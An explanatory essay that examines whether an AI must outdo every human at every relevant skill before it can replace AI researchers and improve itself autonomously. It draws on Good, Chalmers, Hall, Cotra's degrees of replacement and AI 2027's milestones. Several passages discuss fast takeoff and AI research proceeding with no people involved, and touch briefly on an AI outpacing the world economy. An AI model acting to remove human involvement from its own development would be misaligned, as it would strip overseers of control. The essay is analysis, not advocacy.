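# Must an AI Surpass Every Human Before It Can Replace Programmers? The Threshold and What It Means for Self-Improving AI

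## The work of AI research and the idea of self-improvement

AI research is the work of making AI systems better. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the research at the frontier. Their main product is the model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The company sets these numbers by training the program on enormous quantities of text, code and other data. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how that changed at the company. Until 2023, staff typed all their own code. Then they began pasting in snippets from chatbots, and later AI agents (models that can use tools and carry on through many steps) began to edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

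The obvious extrapolation is that AI will one day do AI research without people and produce AI that does it even better. Forecasters disagree about how capable an AI must be before that can happen and how fast progress would be afterwards. Their argument is hard to follow without a fairly concrete picture of what the research involves.

### From an idea to a trained model

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word of a text with the other words, and the computation required grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Suppose a researcher suspects that most of these comparisons contribute nothing, and that a model could skip them and perform just as well with less computation. Coming up with this idea may take an afternoon. She then plans which comparisons to skip, how small a model she can use for a first test, and what result would persuade her to abandon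 the idea.

Next she writes the code, starting from an existing program that trains a small model. She replaces the attention part and tries to run the program. It crashes, she fixes it, and it crashes somewhere else. Crashes are easier to deal with than a program that runs to the end and gives wrong numbers, because a crash comes with an error message. When everything seems to work, she trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them.

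Suppose the new version is a third cheaper and very slightly worse. The loss in quality may come from the idea itself or from a bug she has not found, and it may shrink or grow in a bigger model. Tests at several sizes help because performance often follows a fairly regular curve as models get bigger (a scaling law), and she can extend that curve to larger models. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones.

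Someone more senior usually then decides whether to include the change in a large training run. This is a decision about compute, the processing power used to train and run models and to test ideas. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody can use them to test anything else during that time. If the change is included, engineers adapt the code to run across all those chips, watch for failures and restart the run when hardware breaks. The company then tests the finished model for ability and unsafe behaviour, and finds out whether the gain was real.

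OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September account of how its researchers use AI, lists much the same steps and warns that a failure at any one can hold up the whole process. In practice, researchers don't always follow the steps in order. When they get an odd result halfway through, they form a new hypothesis about the cause and run a new experiment to check it, and sometimes the answer changes the original idea.

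### Programming and research

AI development involves programming, or work close to it: writing and debugging code, getting it to run on thousands of chips and monitoring the run. It also involves research, which consists of coming up with ideas, designing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding how to allocate compute. Anthropic divides the work in about the same way, and its staff think people's remaining advantage lies largely in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the time and compute.

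*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) was the first detailed attempt to find out how the work of AI research divides. It dates from a time when programmers mostly used AI to complete lines of code and answer questions. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asking each for an hour about what they did all day and how much of it an AI might take over. Their answers fell into six areas. He left two of these undivided, communicating and studying other people's work, and broke the other four down further.

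| Area | Tasks | Prospects for automation, as seen in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: research directions, ideas for improvements | Harder |
| | Detailed planning: experiment plans, priorities | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: a first working version | Easier |
| | Performance engineering: making it efficient and able to run at scale | Unclear |
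| | Debugging | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear |
| | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out what the results mean and what caused them | Harder |

Planning took little time, but six of the eight researchers stressed how much depended on it. One explained that if you pick a dull topic, the rest of the project will be dull too. Engineering and debugging took most of the time. One researcher estimated that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would take over 60% of their working time, and another said debugging took about 70% of the time they spent coding. Three of the eight thought the same agent would save very little, perhaps hours or days in a project of several months. The percentages deserve little weight because they are rough guesses from a very small sample. The general split between planning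 and engineering is more believable, since the researchers agreed on it despite disagreeing about almost everything else.

All eight expected automation over the next five years to affect implementation but not hypotheses or analysis. The two with the boldest predictions thought agents would be able to implement experiments from plain-language descriptions by the end of that period, but agents could do so after about two years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

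*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, instead divides the work by job. The research scientist comes up with hypotheses and allocates compute, while the research engineer writes code and keeps experiments from crashing. The report maps these jobs onto Owen's areas, assigning "designing experiments" to the scientist and "analysing results" to the engineer. This mapping fits Owen's details badly, because his interviewees mostly talked about writing and fixing code under "designing experiments" and thought that interpreting results was among the hardest tasks to automate.

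The problem is probably that the areas are too broad. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses a finer breakdown of more than sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), with each task scored from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the output. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores are subjective. It also acknowledges the deeper problem that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

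An AI that replaces programmers would do the work that fills most of the hours in AI research, while people would still choose what to try. An AI that replaces AI researchers would have to make those choices too. People disagree about how far apart these two achievements are. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, bases its argument on the assumption that much of AI research is essentially software engineering. Anthropic similarly holds that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, programming makes up most of AI research.

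One of Owen's interviewees doubted that the two parts can be separated so cleanly. This researcher said that in work nobody has done before, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it requires is part of how you understand the result. If a team hands over all its coding, its judgement might then get worse. The researcher was speaking in 2024 about much weaker tools, and a direct test of the claim would be useful.

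The usual measure of how much AI helps is uplift, the factor by which it speeds up a person's or a team's work. An uplift of 2x means the work goes twice as fast, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which work it refers to. Speed and value can also differ a lot, and a May survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked about them separately. The survey defined value as whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

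Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's July 2026 note on Anthropic's researchers describes two very different situations that fit the eightfold figure. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, with the additional code worth little because other parts of the job now limit how much researchers get done. Or coding may have sped up far less, and researchers produce so much more code because the additional code is useful to them.

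### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in the 1960s. People now use the phrase for arrangements that leave very different amounts of the work to humans, and many arguments about whether it "has started" are about which arrangement the speaker means.

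In the mildest form of self-improvement, people do the research and use AI as a tool to write code or find bugs. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay from November 2026, an OpenAI employee calls this weak recursion and points out that it is ordinary in the history of technology. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go from human level to far beyond it, says such loops are arguably already at work in AI.

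However, AI assistance with research is not enough to create a loop of self-improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the claim that AI assists research from the claim that improvements in AI strengthen that assistance. The first can be true without the second, for example when a new model gets better only at tasks that weren't slowing researchers down.

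Much more changes when AI does most of the steps under human direction. People pick the problem and decide what counts as success, and AI proposes the experiments, runs them and reports back. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's model, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells.

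Most published work has people in a similar position. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers partly by who checks whether a change is an improvement. Nearly all the papers describe systems in which an automatic test does the checking and people audit the outcomes. The rest describe systems in which a person reviews every change or, in a few cases, nobody reviews the changes or the outcomes. The survey covers the leading companies' work only where they have published it, which is a real gap because the most advanced attempts presumably happen there.

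The loop is fully autonomous when no people take part. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached this point. *Iron Makes Iron* calls this strong recursion, which its author believes no technology has ever achieved.

It is less clear how absent people must be. Richard Socher, who runs a start-up called Recursive, envisions an AI that has access to every stage of its own making, from the training data to the last round of training, and then builds a new version of itself. Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* reports that in his account at a Lisbon conference, people still set the goals and rewards. It seems fair to call such a loop fully autonomous if people set the goal once and then leave it alone. If they come back every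 week to choose the next experiments, they are still doing research, and the AI has not replaced them.

The term "recursive self-improvement" also has an older, narrower meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used it in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. The post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls it "hard" when an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals, and "easy" when AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. The dispute over replacing researchers concerns the "easy" kind.

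### The disputed threshold

In 2024, one of Owen's interviewees, a sceptic about automation in the near term, thought that an AI working alongside a researcher could improve their output by 20 to 50% at the very most. The important question, in this person's view, was therefore when AI would stop complementing researchers and start substituting for them. That distinction has held up better than the estimate. In March 2026, the median guess among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. The company suspects that this is somewhat high, but even a somewhat lower figure would be well above a 50% improvement.

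According to one argument in AI forecasting, an AI must surpass the best people at every relevant skill before it can fully replace human researchers. A skill is relevant if AI research would slow or stop without it, and replacement is full when the research continues with no people doing any of the work. Is the argument correct, and if so, will self-improving AI arrive gradually or all at once?

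The second part is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it. Forecasters call takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. People who accept the same threshold have drawn opposite conclusions.

Some infer that change will be gradual. On this view, an AI remains a tool that people use until it passes the whole test, and because the test is so hard, there will be many generations of tools first. Each generation will let people build the next a little sooner. By the time no task still needs a human, AI will have been speeding up research for years, and nobody will be able to say exactly when self-improvement began.

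Others start from the same threshold and expect a sudden change. AI's abilities improve at different rates, so by the time AI surpasses the best human at the last relevant skill, it will have done so long before at most of the others, in some cases by an enormous margin. The first AI able to replace the researchers would then be far better than they are at most of the job from the start, and a company could run as many copies as its compute allowed.

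## The argument that an AI must beat every human at everything relevant

### One activity or all of them

The threshold goes back to Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

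Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, but his inference depends on only one, designing machines. A machine that did this better than anyone would start the explosion even if it were hopeless at history or diplomacy. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything could improve on itself, which leaves open whether a lesser machine could do it too. The claim that an AI *must* beat people at everything first needs a further argument, which Good didn't give.

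In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers begins with a version of the argument about general intelligence, in which the crucial step is an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Because many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing one can measure, he then rebuilds the argument without it. He replaces intelligence with any capacity G that is "self-amplifying", meaning that a system with more of G is also better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G. Suppose people can build a system with 10% more G than they have. That system can build one with at least 10% more again, and after 49 rounds G has grown at least a hundredfold. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, G levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Other abilities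 grow along with G only to the extent that G correlates with them, or with the ability to build systems that have them.

Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, so on his account an AI has to outdo people at only one thing. It might not even have to do that, because he noted that the process could in principle start from a system that is far below human level overall but can improve itself. He added that it isn't obvious any such system will exist.

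But programming in the ordinary sense is probably not self-amplifying. An AI could write flawless code to any specification without knowing what to specify to get a better successor. It would also have to come up with ideas, choose which to test and interpret the results, and once G includes all of that, it covers most of AI research. Chalmers allows for a case like this, in which two capacities amplify themselves only when both are high. The more capacities have to rise together, the closer his condition comes to requiring that an AI be good at everything relevant.

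Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, comes closer to stating a threshold. Programs meant to improve themselves had kept stalling for half a century, and he asked whether there is a level of ability above which a learner can improve without limit. Chimpanzees are clearly below it, because they will never create even a chimp-level AI. He thought the average person might be slightly below it too, while the scientific community as a whole is above it. He concluded that self-improvement could sustain itself indefinitely only with a community of human-level AIs, each as capable as a research scientist.

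That condition is demanding, but much weaker than having to beat everyone. Hall put a research scientist's IQ at about 140 and estimated that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which is a reason to be cautious about guessing which skills AI will master first.

Later writers disagree about the condition, often without noticing. Vinding describes a common belief in *When Machines Improve Machines* that machines will take over their own design once they can perform every cognitive task at least as well as any human. He then quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who say this takeover begins with an AI that has "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". These requirements are very different unless AI design turns out to need nearly every cognitive skill.

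### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the full case for the stricter requirement. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. AI research needs many different skills.
2. As long as some person is better than the AI at one of these skills, it pays to keep that person.
3. The AI has to compete with the best people, using the best tools of the day.
4. So an AI can fully replace human researchers only if it surpasses all of them at every relevant skill.
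5. Autonomous self-improvement requires full replacement.

If all this is right, autonomous self-improvement has to wait for an AI that beats everyone at everything relevant.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, given how many kinds of work Owen's interviewees described. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay on AI that modestly exceeds human ability, mentions a Google paper on medical AI with 50 authors, of whom only eight to ten were experts in machine learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who argues that as knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so projects tend to need more specialists and a small group finds it very hard to get far ahead in every area.

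The case for premise 2 is about money. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments, and one researcher's judgement makes an extra 1% of that spending useful. She is worth $10 million a year to the company, even if AI writes all the code and she does nothing but say no to bad ideas. Her value also tends to rise as AI speeds up the other steps, because the step that still needs her then sets the pace. (Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, describes how this works.)

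Premise 3 is included because people competing with an AI use machines too. An AI that outperforms an unaided researcher may still do worse than a researcher using a slightly older AI. Good expected that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working very closely together, with the machines supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the people supplying imagination.

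Premise 4 follows only if "can fully replace" means "can replace without loss". Premise 2 is about what is profitable, while premise 4 is about what an AI can do. A company whose AI is slightly worse than its best people at choosing experiments could stop using human researchers altogether, and its research would continue less efficiently. The AI would have fully replaced them in the sense that no people do any of the work. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes degrees of replacement (adequacy, parity and supremacy), and much of the confusion about the threshold comes from conflating them.

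Premise 5 is close to true by definition if "autonomous" means that no people take part. It would be false of weaker loops in which people use AI as a tool. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about how AI might accelerate its own development, supposes that a coding assistant does 1% of the work of creating a new AI and that later assistants do 2%, 5% or 50%, all without passing any test of full replacement. The premises limit when people can leave the loop, but not how fast progress can get while they are still in it.

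### Which skills and which people

A "relevant" skill could mean one whose absence would slow AI research or one whose absence would stop it. For example, a laboratory would slow down slightly without the world's best debugger but would stop without any debugging. Under the first definition, the list of relevant skills is very long, and the AI has to be the best at all of them. Under the second, the list is shorter, and the AI only has to be competent. The argument requires the first definition, because premise 2 depends on people being worth keeping for a small improvement.

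Relevance also depends on who is doing the research. Human researchers have to explain ideas to one another, write up results and train newcomers. Communication was one of the six areas of work in Owen's interviews. Copies of an AI may need much less of it. *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that AIs might share memories directly. A team of AIs could also clone the one member who understands some part of the system, while a human team often has to wait for that person. An AI that was bad at explaining itself to people might therefore run a laboratory well without them. It would also need abilities that human researchers have never needed, such as coordinating ten thousand copies of itself so that they don't all run the same experiment.

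A defender of the argument can accept all of this and revise the list of relevant skills. Whatever skills an AI laboratory turns out to need, a company still has a reason to keep people who are better than AI at one of them. This reply is fair, but it makes the threshold harder to use in a forecast, because nobody can check today's AI against a list of skills that depends on how future AI will organise its work.

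A collection of AI systems, rather than a single one, could meet the requirement to beat every human at everything relevant. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that software would outperform people at more and more specific tasks, but that further profound issues arise only with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". The chess program Deep Blue, for example, could beat people at chess but do nothing else. A company could still cover all the relevant tasks by combining specialised systems, such as one that writes code and another that chooses experiments. Something would then have to divide the work among them and notice when they contradict each other. If people are best at that, the company still needs them, so coordination is one of the tasks at which the collection must beat every human.

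"All humans" is the vaguest part of the argument. Good compared the machine with any individual, however clever. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* narrows the comparison to one company's staff and one kind of work, defining a "superhuman coder" as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The best person at one skill is rarely the best at another, so an AI that must beat every human at everything relevant has to beat an imaginary person who combines the best debugger's debugging, the best theorist's ideas and the best manager's sense of priorities. No company employs such a person, or even the world's best person at each skill.

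A team is harder to beat than any of its members. An AI could equal each of them separately and still do worse than the group if the members tend to catch each other's mistakes and the AI's copies all make the same ones. The whole field is harder still to beat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, Hall argues that an AI trying to improve itself into a world power would have to outpace the entire world economy, which then comprised seven billion people, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. But a company that replaced its own researchers wouldn't have to match the field, because its AI could keep reading everyone else's papers, as the researchers did. The sensible comparison for a single company is with the people it could employ. The comparison with the whole field matters only if the claim is that AI research everywhere could continue without people.

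Premise 3 has an odd consequence when the researcher can use the same AI she is competing with. She can ask it what it would do and then do that. If she overrules it only when she is more likely to be right, the two together will do at least as well as the AI alone, however good it becomes. The AI can do better alone only if she misjudges when to overrule it, or if involving her takes too much time or money. On a strict reading, then, premise 3 makes the threshold depend on whether involving people makes things worse. An AI's test scores would not be enough to settle that, because the answer also depends on how well people judge when to defer.

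### Worse at everything and still worth keeping

Even if an AI surpasses every researcher at every relevant skill, keeping the researchers might still be worthwhile. Suppose that in a day a person can write 10 modules of code or make 4 good choices of experiment, while one running copy of the AI can write 100 modules or make 5 good choices. The copy is better at both, but it gives up 20 modules for each choice it makes, while the person gives up only 2.5. So the person should choose experiments and the copy should write code. Economists call this comparative advantage, and they use it to explain why a country can gain by importing goods that it could produce more efficiently itself.

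Suppose each experiment takes one good choice and 20 modules of code. Ten copies of the AI working alone would split their time evenly between choosing and coding and complete 25 experiments a day. If ten people joined them and only made choices, the people would supply 40 choices a day, the copies could spend most of their time coding, and the total would rise to 45 experiments. The company would therefore lose 20 experiments a day by dismissing these people, even though they are worse than the AI at everything.

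With a thousand copies, the AI completes 2,500 experiments alone and 2,520 with the same ten people. The people do as much as before, the work of eight copies. They are worth keeping as long as they cost less than running eight copies. If a copy costs $50 a day, that is $400 a day for all ten, and no researcher will work for $40 a day. Comparative advantage means there is always something useful for people to do, but it doesn't guarantee the work will pay enough to live on. It also doesn't account for the difficulty of working together. If waiting for people's choices slows the thousand copies by just 1%, total output drops to 2,495 experiments, and the company is better off without the people.

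The outcome therefore depends on how scarce copies of the AI are. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive. He even thought that building a machine with only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, though he guessed that for double the cost one could build an ultraintelligent one. With only one such machine in the world, people would still have had plenty of work. Today the large expense is training a model, and a company can then run as many copies as its compute allows. But compute is still limited, and a chip that is running a copy of the AI can't run an experiment at the same time, so copies could remain scarce for quite a while after the AI has become better than everyone.

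The shortage of compute can also make people less useful. If the company has enough chips for only 20 experiments a day, ten copies of the AI already choose more good experiments than it can run, and another 40 copies would add nothing. The company then needs to find the best 20 experiments. People would help only if they sometimes saw something the AI missed, in which case the AI would not have surpassed them at every relevant skill.

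Defenders can reply that their argument treats surpassing everyone as necessary for replacement, but not sufficient, so the example doesn't refute it. This seems right. If anything, the example strengthens their position. Premise 2 was too modest, because a person can be worth keeping even if they aren't better than the AI at anything. The example is a problem for people who assume that researchers will leave on the day an AI overtakes the last of them.

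### Replacing better judgement with more attempts

The opposite objection is stronger. An AI may not have to surpass everyone, because it could be worse than the best people at some relevant skill and make up for it by being cheap.

An AI could have worse research taste than an excellent researcher and still get more successes for the same money. Suppose that the researcher spends $100 of her time choosing an experiment, and one in five of her choices succeeds. The AI spends $1 per choice, and one in fifty succeeds, a rate ten times lower. For $100, the AI can make a hundred choices, of which two will succeed on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, compared with 20% for the researcher's single choice.

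Someone has to run the experiments too, and that costs money whoever chose them. If choosing costs *k*, running and checking the experiment costs *c*, and the chance of success is *p*, then the average cost of a success is (*k* + *c*)/*p*. With the figures above, the comparison looks like this:

| Cost of running and checking one experiment | Researcher's cost per success | AI's cost per success |
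|---|---|---|
| $1 | $505 | $100 |
| $10 | $550 | $550 |
| $1,000 | $5,500 | $50,050 |

The AI wins when experiments are cheap, ties at $10 each and loses badly when they are expensive. This is because its cheaper choices help only when choosing is a large part of the total cost. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

AI research has both kinds of experiment. A small model may take minutes to train, and if an automatic score can tell whether a change helped, an AI can try thousands of changes. Anthropic's agents had some of this advantage in their work on weak supervisors, where people had written the scoring rule in advance and compute cost about $22 per agent-hour. A company can't try a hundred large training runs and keep the best one, so it needs a person or an AI with good judgement. Defenders can reasonably say that the most valuable decisions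 are of this kind. How far an AI could replace that judgement with many tests on small models depends on how reliably the results carry over to large ones.

Making more attempts also doesn't help when each has no chance of success. Hall's chimpanzees illustrate this, since neither more time nor more chimpanzees would solve their problem. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a more gradual version of this limit. A weaker programmer may plan twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Harder projects need more layers of planning, and the penalties multiply with each layer until the programmer can't finish at all. The essay's historical example is Einstein. Physicists generally think that someone else would have found special relativity fairly soon, because the experimental evidence was there, but that general relativity might have had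 to wait until much later. A large number of good physicists would therefore have been a substitute for Einstein on special relativity, but perhaps not on general relativity.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay puts the case for quantity more strongly, claiming that one Einstein with a million "village idiots" working for him could make progress in AI much faster than Einstein alone. The example is about how much weak assistants can add to a brilliant person, and it gives no reason to think they could manage without him. It therefore fails as an argument against the threshold, although it is a good argument that research could speed up enormously before any AI crosses it.

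Even where more attempts help, each additional one usually helps less. *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, a forum post, argues that 70 billion people wouldn't be much better than 7 billion at improving the future, so adding artificial brains shouldn't help much either. The analogy is weak because most people don't do research and each takes decades to raise and educate, while a company can copy a trained AI and set every copy to work on the same problem. *Intermediate Superintelligence* makes a more careful argument about research itself, suggesting that a million Einsteins on a single project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, include diminishing returns to parallel labour among the assumptions of their model.

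Copies of an AI also think alike, which is a further problem. The 87% figure assumes a hundred independent attempts. If the copies all propose the same experiment, the chance of success falls back to 2%. Hall had a similar worry about a single mind with unlimited time, which might become so set in its ways that it never escaped a bad idea. A scientific community can escape because its members are biased in different directions, and now and then a maverick turns out to be right. A company could try to imitate this by using different models or giving its copies different instructions. This seems likely to help, but how much would have to be tested. It might also be worth keeping a few people with unusual ideas for longer than their average success rate would suggest.

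The defender could still save premise 4 by changing what "surpass" means. If an AI gets more successful experiments than the researcher for the same budget, perhaps it has surpassed her at choosing experiments. By that measure, the AI in the first row of the table is five times better than she is.

The argument survives if it is reduced to the claim that a company can replace its researchers without loss once AI gets equally good results for the money without them. This is hard to deny, but it gives little help in predicting when that will happen. It also no longer supports one conclusion people draw from the threshold, that the first AI able to replace researchers will have better judgement than any of them. That AI might have clearly worse taste than the company's best researcher and still replace her, because it can be wrong much more often and still get equally good results for the money.

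## Degrees of replacement, from managing alone to not needing people

If all the researchers left an AI company, its research might continue slowly, continue at a decent pace or even speed up. Each outcome would count as replacement in some sense, and each would require something different of the AI. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three degrees of replacement by how much output would change if the people left.

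If people stopped doing any farm work, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. Farmers have far better machines now, but the combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve. If farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. These two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the harvest is due to the tractor.

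Call the rate of progress *B* when people and AI work together, *H* when people work without AI, and *A* when AI works without people. Cotra's degrees then come out as follows:

- Adequacy: *A* > 0. AI alone makes at least some progress.
- Parity: *A* > *H*. Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: *A* > *B*. Removing the people would speed progress up.

### Adequacy

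An adequate AI can be worse than every human researcher at every relevant skill, as long as it is good enough at each skill that research doesn't stop.

Cotra thinks today's agents probably fail even this test. She expects that if giant teams of them replaced the staff of an AI company, they would get badly stuck and research would halt within weeks. But she isn't sure, because agents can already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might push the frontier forward a little over several years.

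Her definition doesn't specify how long the AI has to keep making progress alone. A team of agents could spend a month finishing experiments that people had already planned, then run out of useful things to do. Most people wouldn't call that replacement. A sensible test would last at least until the AI had used up the ideas people left behind.

No company is likely to run this test, because handing research over to AI that can only just manage alone would mean giving up nearly all progress. Cotra therefore expects AI to reach adequacy without anyone being able to tell when.

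### Parity and crossover

AI can reach parity long before it is as good as people, despite what the term suggests. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 25 with people alone and 30 with AI alone. Losing the AI would reduce its yearly progress by 75 units and losing the people would reduce it by 70, so the company has reached parity even though its research would slow by 70% without people.

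More generally, *B*/*H* is the uplift that AI gives to the research as a whole, and AI reaches parity when *A*/*B* is greater than one divided by that uplift. With an uplift of 4x, AI alone has to sustain more than a quarter of the joint pace, and with 10x, more than a tenth. So the more AI helps people, the smaller the share of the joint pace it has to sustain alone to reach parity. Cotra expects people to be better than AI at many important subtasks when parity first arrives, and she expects productivity to suffer substantially if AI has to take over those subtasks.

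Cotra had earlier used a different definition, for what she called full automation of AI research. By that definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and says she had in mind AI somewhat better than parity. Passing the test does require better than parity if the uplift is at least 1.33x, because people alone then manage at most 75% of the joint pace. With a smaller uplift, an AI could pass without reaching parity. That might happen if compute were so scarce that neither people nor AI made much difference to the pace.

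In a survey published in its autumn 2026 update on research acceleration, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If the agents had reached parity, a team would give up everyone, so the survey is some evidence that OpenAI's researchers don't think they have. But 40% doesn't mean that the agents are 40% of the way there, because the last few people on a team may be the ones who keep the agents from getting stuck, which would make them much more valuable than the first few to leave.

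By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). This ratio is not evidence of parity, because it counts only hours, and a machine can do most of the work without matching the abilities of the people who use it.

Nick Bostrom proposed a threshold similar to parity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called it "crossover", the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. This definition seems to assume that one can divide the credit between the system and everyone else, which raises the tractor problem again. Cotra's parity avoids this by comparing two losses. Crossover also covers more people than parity does, because it counts outsiders whose work improves the system. An AI company could dismiss all its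 researchers and still fall short of crossover if its AI relied mostly on ideas from other people's papers. But an AI can pass crossover while still being very bad at some of the work, provided that people contribute little there compared with what the AI contributes elsewhere.

### Supremacy

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now use computers alone. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by deferring to their own program on every move, so the person only adds cost. In a whole industry, supremacy would mean that people contributed too little to justify the effort of working with them, or even the cost of the food they need to live.

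This is much closer to the claim that an AI must beat every human at everything relevant, but it still differs in two ways. First, as with the thousand copies and ten people earlier, the delay from waiting for people can outweigh what they contribute, even where they have better judgement.

The other gap is that supremacy compares keeping everyone with keeping no one. Imagine a company with a thousand researchers, most of whom now slow the AI down. It makes 95 units of progress a year with all of them and 100 with none, so it has reached supremacy. But it might make 102 if it kept only the ten best. The argument for surpassing everyone depends on a stricter threshold than Cotra's, one at which no individual is worth keeping.

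Cotra gives rough dates. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years of her post and wouldn't be totally shocked if it already has. Parity might take another couple of years. She expects supremacy within a year after that, because parity would in effect add millions of researchers to the thousands now working on AI.

Even then AI would depend on people for chips, factories and power plants. Cotra treats making and running these as a separate domain, AI production, with its own levels of adequacy, parity and supremacy. An AI with supremacy in research could therefore be a long way from adequacy in production. She thinks supremacy in production would require such varied physical and scientific skills that people would be worse than useless at almost any physical task with a measurable outcome. AI research requires a much narrower range of skills. Designing a better training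 method, for example, doesn't require knowing how to mine copper.

### Automated coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, defines its milestones by jobs. The lowest is the Automated Coder, which *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. The group has since said that an AI reaches this milestone when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

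The second version is parity for coding, which is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that AI will be making coding about 20 times faster when the milestone arrives. By the arithmetic above, AI alone would then need to sustain only a twentieth of the joint pace, though it might well do much better. An Automated Coder also doesn't need to be good at deciding what to code.

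The superhuman coder milestone in AI 2027's April 2025 forecast is much stricter. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The agents must also be that much faster, on average, than other top coders with different skills. The superhuman AI researcher must meet the same conditions across the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI exactly as good as the best researcher, working at human speed, would fall far short of this milestone, although a company might replace many people with it.

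The forecast gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. One reason is that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI. Another is that a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know, rather than in how they plan or notice when they are stuck.

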